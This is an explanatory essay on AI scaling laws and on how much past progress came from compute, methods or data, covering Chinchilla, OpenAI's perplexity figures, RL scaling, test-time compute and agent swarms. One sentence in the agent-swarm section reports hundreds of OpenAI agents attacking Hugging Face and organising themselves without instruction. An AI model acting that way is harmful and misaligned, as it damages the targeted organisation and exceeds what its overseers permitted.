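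Small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do. The same formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. The improvement was also uneven, and the formula could not have predicted which subjects would improve. Chinchilla scored ten points higher than Gopher in high-school world history, the same in machine learning, five points lower in college mathematics, and two points lower in formal logic.

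The constants describe transformers that read each piece of text about once. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against treating the exponents as universal, since estimates vary with the model and the method of fitting. Hoffmann's three methods gave slightly different results, with the fitted formula favouring smaller models than the other two. The 2026 paper urges researchers to look for training methods with larger exponents. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.28, ten times the compute would cut the data penalty by 44% instead of 28%, and the advantage would grow with each further increase in compute. A developer who only scales up existing methods would not discover such an improvement.

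Chinchilla's gain came from dividing the same compute better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that this was equivalent to cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4. Developers have since moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer than the formula recommends.

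### OpenAI's record of prediction error

Leading companies usually keep their models' losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen in training. Code is more predictable than prose, so the figures are not comparable with Hoffmann's.

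GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A more recent model scored about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%.

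Pachocki connects these numbers with what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. OpenAI began solving open mathematical problems one after another once it switched to the model at 0.76. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates most of a model's abilities in latent form, and reinforcement learning and other techniques then draw them out. His view is close to Branwen's argument that better prediction must eventually bring understanding, but Pachocki supports it with a company's internal measurements.

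The record is good evidence that OpenAI can still lower prediction error, which many people doubted in 2025. It is weaker evidence that lower error caused the mathematical results. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the two are correlated, but nearly everything else about the models was also improving. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear at 0.7 either. We cannot predict from the next model's expected loss whether it will learn from experience or plan well over several months.

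The timing also complicates Pachocki's account. Mowshowitz pointed out that the score had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and fell steeply only from GPT-5.3 onwards. Yet the models improved a great deal during the flat period. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best reasoning models rose from about 137 points in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, while non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year. Most of that progress must have come from reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure this progress, since reasoning step by step does not lower a model's score.

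Part of the flat period could be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, a better model could have received the same score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also suspects that the shape of the graph reflects how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer, which avoids the tokenizer problem. The model scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

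Unlike Hoffmann's models, OpenAI's differ in many ways besides size, and the company did not publish how much compute each one used. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. This is therefore evidence that pretraining contributed to progress, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from scaling.

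### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lacked the fairly settled recipe that pretraining already had when researchers measured its curves, and for years developers mostly compared methods in short runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the scaling law that Patel told Amodei was missing. The study, by researchers at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip).

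Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then compared each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers were right, the average was 0.25, so a right answer counted as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, and training made the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. If all 16 were wrong, every score equalled the average and the model learned nothing from that problem. The method therefore requires a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason pretraining still matters.

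Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted this curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A and B are unrelated to Hoffmann's A and B. If B is 1, the model has made half of the gain at M, three quarters at three times M, and 90% at nine times M. Reaching 99% takes 99 times M, which is eleven times the compute needed to reach 90%.

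The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They estimated that their best recipe, ScaleRL, would level off at 61%, give or take about 2 percentage points, however long they continued training with the same model, problems and method.

Different training recipes had different performance ceilings. In the starting recipe, small rounding differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them limited the ceiling to 0.52. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it to 0.61, a gain that more chips could not have produced under the old recipe. But the effect depended on the rest of the method, since removing the same fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Many other popular techniques changed how fast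 the model improved but left the ceiling roughly the same.

Some choices that looked worse in short runs did better in long ones. Allowing the model 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the performance it could eventually reach, and training on more problems at a time had a similar effect. The researchers presented this as an example of Sutton's bitter lesson. It also illustrates the middle reading well, because ScaleRL combined existing methods, and the researchers needed experiments to find out which ones were worth a large amount of compute.

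Using a larger model also helped. One with 16 specialised parts beat the small model's result with only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so the ceiling of 0.61 does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. That ceiling was also measured on problems of the same kind as those in training. The model improved on a separate mathematics contest as well, but the study did not test whether practice on mathematics helps with other kinds of work, such as running a business.

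Toby Ord was much more pessimistic about the compute needed to improve scores through reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing its scores on AIME, a demanding mathematics contest for school students. A hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Because each tenfold increase in training compute raised the score only half as much, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a ten-thousandfold increase. A later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and its successor, o3, roughly matched this estimate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

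Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggested that matching the usual hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations takes about 1,000 times more compute when the model is used, or three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many, it would take six, or a millionfold increase, to match one new generation of GPT. Ord attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies. In pretraining the model learns from every token, whereas a long attempt at a mathematics problem may reveal only whether the answer was right. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

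At first, developers could still scale up reinforcement learning at little extra cost, because they started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, using ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close to it.

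The direction of Ord's argument is more secure than the size of his estimate. He read the trends off charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis, and the charts covered only one company's models and one contest. His conversions also multiply any error. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, instead of twice as many, his estimate would fall from a million to about 30,000. He also assumes roughly the same training method throughout, but Khatri and colleagues found that the method changes both how fast performance improves and where it levels off.

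Ord suggested that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. OpenAI's later record counts against that, because its pretraining scores, where lower is better, began falling steeply again within about a year. His argument still makes it unlikely that anyone can reach AGI just by scaling up the reinforcement learning methods of 2025.

### Longer reasoning

Many people first learned about test-time scaling from OpenAI's o1 charts. Ord described the score in them as rising in a nearly straight line from 20% to 80% as the compute for each answer increased a hundredfold. He found similar slopes for Anthropic's first reasoning model and on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For some combinations of model and test, scores level off earlier.

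A straight line on such a logarithmic chart shows diminishing returns, though it is easily mistaken for steady ones. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents when the model is right 20% of the time. On o1's slope, reaching 50% would cost $1 per answer and reaching 80% would cost $10. The first thirty points would therefore add 90 cents to the cost of each answer, and the next thirty would add $9.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on the task. Few people would spend $10,000 on an email draft, but a company might pay that for a new drug candidate. Very expensive answers can also be a useful preview if later models reach the same level more cheaply. But Ord thinks of test-time compute as giving a model more time to solve a problem, not more intelligence.

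James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, has since drawn a distinction that makes the picture more favourable to scaling. It separates gains within the range of compute a model used per task in training from gains beyond that range, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning in training. Early reasoning models such as o1 would probably have stopped improving at around that length, but Tillman argues that some newer models keep getting better at a million tokens or more.

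Tillman sets the limit at the 99th percentile so that one unusually long training task doesn't distort the measurement. At least 99% of the training compute must have gone to tasks no larger than this limit. He describes performance past the limit with two numbers, the ceiling and the slope. The ceiling is the multiple of the limit at which more compute stops improving performance, so a model that improves up to 20 times the limit has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the actual gain divided by the gain predicted by extending the earlier curve. If the curve predicts a rise from 60% to 80% and the model reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5.

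This matters because a developer that had to train a model on month-long projects before it could carry them out would need enormous amounts of compute for each training example. If the model extrapolates well, the developer can train it on shorter tasks and let it run for longer. Tillman thinks companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress. A model that cannot distinguish a slightly better business plan from a slightly worse one has little basis for improving its plan, however long it runs.

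Outsiders can rarely check these claims because companies do not publish how much compute their models used per task in training. A model that succeeds on a long run may be extrapolating from shorter training tasks, or it may have practised at that length. Users cannot tell which, but only extrapolation would save the developer the compute that long training tasks require.

### Many agents at once

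Developers can also use test-time compute to run many agents in parallel. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This result alone does not show that a million agents would solve much harder problems.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in the newsletter Noahpinion in October 2026 that extra agents add speed more than ability. A hundred agents can fix a hundred unrelated software bugs about a hundred times as fast as one. On a single hard problem, the gain depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance is one in a million, even 10,000 attempts raise it only to about 1%. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, and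 something still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Naam ranks different kinds of scaling by how sharply their returns diminish. In the best ordinary case, twice the input produces twice the output. In a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns, like those in OpenAI's o1 charts, are worse, and the worst curves are those on which each tenfold increase in input adds less than the one before. He finds that pretraining loss follows a power law and that many test-time results are roughly logarithmic. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams of agents shows logarithmic or worse returns, though he says there is less evidence than he would like.

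One of his figures is that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If a power law connected the two, its exponent would be about 0.1, near the bottom of his ladder. That probably understates what the agents contributed. Experiments also need chips, so a shortage would limit their number however good the agents were, and the count leaves out any improvement in the experiments' quality.

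Naam mainly disputes the assumption that a very large population of AI researchers would make progress correspondingly fast. He cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. The results from teams of agents are far below that, but they come from today's agents, and the comparison would change if agents became better at working together.

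According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, lets them message each other, and rewards them for reaching goals together. Earlier systems relied on hierarchies that people designed in advance. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, called such cooperation very difficult to train. When hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. A swarm can also handle more text at once than a single model can, because each agent needs to keep only part of the problem in view.

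Measurements on agents that never practised cooperation may therefore be a poor guide to agents that have, just as a curve for one reinforcement-learning recipe does not give the ceiling of another. The Navier–Stokes result is a single success with 10,000 agents, which does not show whether 100 could have done the same. A better test would give the same hard problems to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, once with equal time and once with equal total compute. If the larger teams did better only when they had more compute, the gain would come from the extra calculation, but if they also did better on equal compute, the cooperation itself would be contributing something.

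## Studies that divide past progress between compute and new methods

Scaling experiments hold the method fixed, but developers have usually changed their methods while adding compute. In the decade to 2023, they replaced older kinds of network with the transformer, altered most of its parts, and raised the compute in their training runs about a millionfold. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from new methods. The record supports buying more chips if nearly all the improvement came from compute, but it supports spending on research if the improvement came from a steady stream of inventions.

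### Compute-equivalent gain

Studies usually compare new methods with added compute by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new method's result. If a developer needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model to a certain prediction error, and a new method reaches the same error with 2 × 10²⁰, the new method has a gain of 4. If the developer also uses ten times as much compute as before, its "effective compute" rises 40-fold.

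Gains from compute and new methods multiply, so researchers usually split the credit using logarithms. If compute contributes a factor of 10 and a new method a factor of 4, their base-10 logarithms are 1 and about 0.6, which add up to about 1.6. Compute then gets 62% of the credit and the method 38%.

A single number can describe the gain from a new method only if that gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 4 at every scale, one small experiment is enough to measure it. But f(C) can grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.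 The gain from such a scale-dependent method is hard to interpret without knowing the scale at which it was measured.

The unit also works only if the old method could eventually match the new one given enough compute. If the old method levels off first, as the weaker reinforcement-learning recipes did in the study by Khatri and colleagues, no amount of compute is equivalent and the gain is undefined. Studies that use this unit can therefore compare ways of improving abilities that older systems already had to some extent, but they cannot measure the contribution of an invention that supplied a new ability, which is the kind of invention critics of scaling have in mind.

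### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text, one from Wikipedia and one an older collection called the Penn Treebank. For each model they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the prediction error. They then took Hoffmann's scaling formula and added the assumption that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

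N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The growth rates a and b come from fitting the formula to the data. If b were 0.7, one token in 2020 would have the same effect as about two tokens in 2019.

The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used rose about a millionfold over the same period. Together, these gains amount to 10.3 tenfold increases in effective compute, of which six, or 58%, came from using more compute. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain from new methods.

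They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose extra compute alone would raise a score by 10 points and a new method alone by 2, but both together raise it by 30. If the method came first, it would get 2 points and compute 28. If compute came first, it would get 10 and the method 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives compute 19 points and the method 11. Averaging favours neither compute nor the method, but 18 of the 30 points came from combining them, and splitting those points evenly is only a convention.

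On this measure, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which two models Ho and colleagues compared. New methods accounted for 41% of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only about 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Their share fell because spending on compute grew faster. The estimated rate of progress in methods held steady or rose slightly, so the team did not conclude that invention had slowed. The transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with a range from 3 to 46, but the team noted that this might undervalue it if the transformer also made the later growth in compute worthwhile.

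Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Some companies have better methods than others, and they take this into account when choosing how much data and compute to use. A company might have such good methods that it can release the best model using a modest amount of data, and so not collect more. A statistician who can see how much data each company used, but not how good its methods were, will conclude that data matters little. When using the formula, the statistician will then attribute too much of the improvement over the years to better methods.

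Some evidence suggests that this happened. Experiments that held the method fixed put β, the exponent for data in Hoffmann's formula, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical data. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Because this is an exponential growth rate, the gain of 22,000 would shrink to about 3 if the correction applied to the whole estimate.

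Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if the companies with the best methods also tend to have the largest datasets. In simulations where methods really improved by 45% a year, Whitfill found that the procedure could produce estimates of 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the bias. The objection leaves little support for the 22,000 figure but doesn't provide a better estimate.

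Ho accepted the point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also compiled later estimates by others, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year including their margins of error. Comparing individual models can produce very misleading estimates when there are so few of them. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about one-fifth of the training compute, which as an annual rate would be a 244-million-fold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, also produced a very wide range of estimates and had too few models to check whether gains depend on scale.

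Several well-known estimates cluster around three- or fourfold a year. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because two of the three figures it discusses concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one. Ho's best guess, counting every stage of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

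### 809 models and one exam

A more recent study had many more models to work with, though over a shorter period. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

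ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The period term represents progress in methods shared across the field. The company term represents whatever lets one developer do better than others with the same compute, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is zero when the score is 50%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A score of 50% rises to 69% after the first tenfold increase, 83% after the second and 91% after the third. The gains shrink because the score cannot pass 100%.

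The same coefficient can convert the gain from better methods into an equivalent increase in compute. Models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first third with equal compute. Dividing 0.69 by the coefficient, 0.79, gives 0.88 orders of magnitude, so better methods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Over roughly the same time, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

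For small models, the result is the opposite, with new methods contributing more than compute. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with one-fiftieth of the compute. The study uses log-odds to divide both changes in score between compute and new methods.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Small model: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
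|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared by the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

So the same record can support either side. More compute mostly explains how the best models became so good, while better methods mostly explain why reaching a given level of ability now takes so much less compute.

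Compute's +2.9 is more than the whole improvement of 2.5, which is a reason for some suspicion. The −1.3 below it means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's. One possible reason is that the coefficient of 0.79 is an average over 809 mostly small models, and the curve may be flatter for the largest ones. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the 61 largest models from major developers separately, ten times the compute added only 0.47. At that rate, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or two-thirds of the improvement, and would still be the largest single cause. The shared progress in methods would be worth a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. These figures have wide margins of error because the group is small.

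Among small models, some developers appear far more efficient than others, with Microsoft getting about 60 times as much from its compute as the average small developer. But a company can train a small model on text generated by a large one, or train it to imitate the large one directly, which researchers call distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent gain from better methods in small models comes from earlier scaling.

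The study relies mainly on one exam, though a mathematics test gave similar results, with shared methods worth a factor of 11. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the number of parameters and tokens, using the usual rule of thumb. For the leading companies' secret models, they relied on an outsider's guesses at both numbers. Without those models, the best performer was DeepSeek-V3, and compute still contributed about twice as much as shared methods. They left out ten reasoning models because nobody had published how much compute these used while answering. Including these models made progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale.

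The study's data end in March 2025, so it missed most of the growth in reinforcement learning, and the balance may have shifted since. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that an acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* answer that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

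### Taking the inventions out again

Statistical studies are limited to the models that companies happened to build. In an experiment called an ablation, researchers can remove one invention from a model, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain.

The experiments began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Each experiment swapped one component for an older version, retuned the size of the training steps, and measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error.

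| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Determines how strongly each unit responds to its input | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | Marks the position of each token in the text | 1.44 |
| AdamW optimiser | Adjusts the weights after each training step | 1.67 |
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps numbers in a workable range | 1.87 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the training steps over time | under 1.05 |

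None of these reached a factor of 2, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early transformer, would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Reverting four of the later components at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

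Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern network are adapted to one another. If so, studies that measure the gain from each invention separately and multiply the results will overstate how much new methods contributed to past progress. Similarly, a Ford Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

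Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and designs with specialised parts, the total came to about 76, far below 22,000. The team's explanation was that most of the gains don't appear in small models. It trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to each architecture. Ten times the compute cut the reducible part of the error by 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs.

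Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times as much. In the experiments, the LSTM used 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a modest level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both curves gives a gap of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and several hundredfold at those of 2023. A transformer with the four older components had almost the same slope as the modern one, so their modern replacements helped by about the same factor at every size.

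The other scale-dependent change was the better split between model size and training text that Hoffmann's team found. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its effect from Hoffmann's formula instead of measuring it. They calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice from Kaplan's team, and found that the waste grows with the compute budget. The calculation assumes that developers followed that advice, which is unclear for many models.

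The reconstruction gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better split between size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other methods | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

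On this account, two changes, both of which grew more valuable as compute increased, produced 88% of the progress in methods, and many smaller improvements produced the rest. The two changes gave gains of 352-fold and 3.7-fold, or about 1,300-fold together, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the 88% share is a ratio of logarithms (3.11 divided by 3.53) rather than the 39% that comes from dividing 1,300 by 3,360.

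This large conclusion rests on very small models. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the largest K2-Horizon model has about 13,000 times as many. Ho wrote that the work involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and small errors in slope become large over that distance. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or about 36,000, respectively, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that share is more certain than the total.

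They also point out that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster as compute grows. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers tend to do relatively better on longer ones.

Some later findings would raise the 88% share of scale-dependent methods, and others would lower it. The reconstruction assigns a constant 2-fold gain to the mixture-of-experts design, the K2 model's arrangement of specialised parts. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for larger runs and found that it grows with compute, which would raise the share. Pointing the other way, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of prediction error fell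 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and attributes this to better algorithms. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and it was small by today's standards, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growing scale can explain the improvement. Training time can also fall without any saving in FLOP, when software keeps the chips busier, but a factor of 700 is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models have gained little since the transformer.

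### How much of it was better data

When methods improve, neither kind of study can distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the gains came mostly from the text. Developers once used raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add synthetic material aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025, such as new attention designs and reinforcement learning. But he thought reinforcement learning also owed a good deal to data, since it depends on a capable pretrained model.

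In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better training text with those from better model recipes. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the recipes on the different collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because a model's prediction error depends on the text it is tested on, they compared the models on ten fairly easy question sets instead. Six years of better text had the same effect as increasing training compute by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes the same effect as a factor of 3.7.

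Multiplying the two gains would give 44, but the newest recipe on the newest text was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on 2019 text. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall when they combined components. The combined gain is only about 1.6-fold a year, roughly half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable or too slow to finish, and memory runs out. Much of the research on models went into removing these obstacles, which don't arise in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Careful filtering of training text may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering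 could become a disadvantage once there is enough compute.

If most of the progress came from better data, that is a problem for both supporters and critics of scaling. Choosing and cleaning text is a method, and it takes a lot of human effort. But it gives the same kind of learner better material to learn from, which isn't the kind of research that critics of scaling are calling for.

### Why the two causes resist separation

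All of these studies are attempts to divide credit between causes that worked together. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a large part of the gain came from combining the two, like the 18 points in the Shapley example. The transformer would have been a useful but smaller improvement at 2017 levels of compute, and 2023 levels of compute would have produced far less progress with LSTMs.

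The regression by Mertens and colleagues cannot detect such combinations because it adds compute and methods as separate terms. When they allowed the effect of compute to change over time, the estimated effect was about a quarter larger in the last period than in the first. This is consistent with newer methods making better use of scale, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

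Even the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same modern design every year with more compute and invents nothing. Its methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but they show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. A steady exponential trend in "algorithmic progress" may therefore only reflect a steady trend in spending.

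Developing new methods also uses compute, as the large experimental budgets at OpenAI suggest. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much. He listed 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the papers that introduced them. Nine of the methods needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. For the others, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year.

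The amounts of compute were still small. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, while pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 50,000 times as much. Barnett estimated that researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight modern chips, could still have developed about half of the 36 methods.

This is fairly good evidence that new ideas do not require enormous compute, but it leaves out some of the compute used to develop and test them. Barnett counted only published experiments, which excludes failed attempts, preliminary trials and most later work that checked whether an invention still helped at full scale. The excluded work may have used more compute than the published experiments. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at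 large scale", according to Epoch AI. Conversely, a method that helps only at large scale may look mediocre in a small trial, and researchers without much compute would have no reason to keep it.

The history fits the middle reading of the scaling claim better than the strong one. Compute supplied most of the gain at the frontier, but a few inventions determined how much each unit of compute improved performance. The history gives less support to the expectation that methods needing no extra scale will bring decisive gains, since there seem to be many such methods, each with a small effect, at least for prediction error and exam scores. The GPT-2 figure is the main exception.

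### Measuring against last year's methods

Much of the interest in scale-dependent methods comes from the question of whether better methods alone could keep progress going if AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed about the same. Past rates of algorithmic progress would be a poor guide if most of that progress came from old inventions becoming more useful as compute increased.

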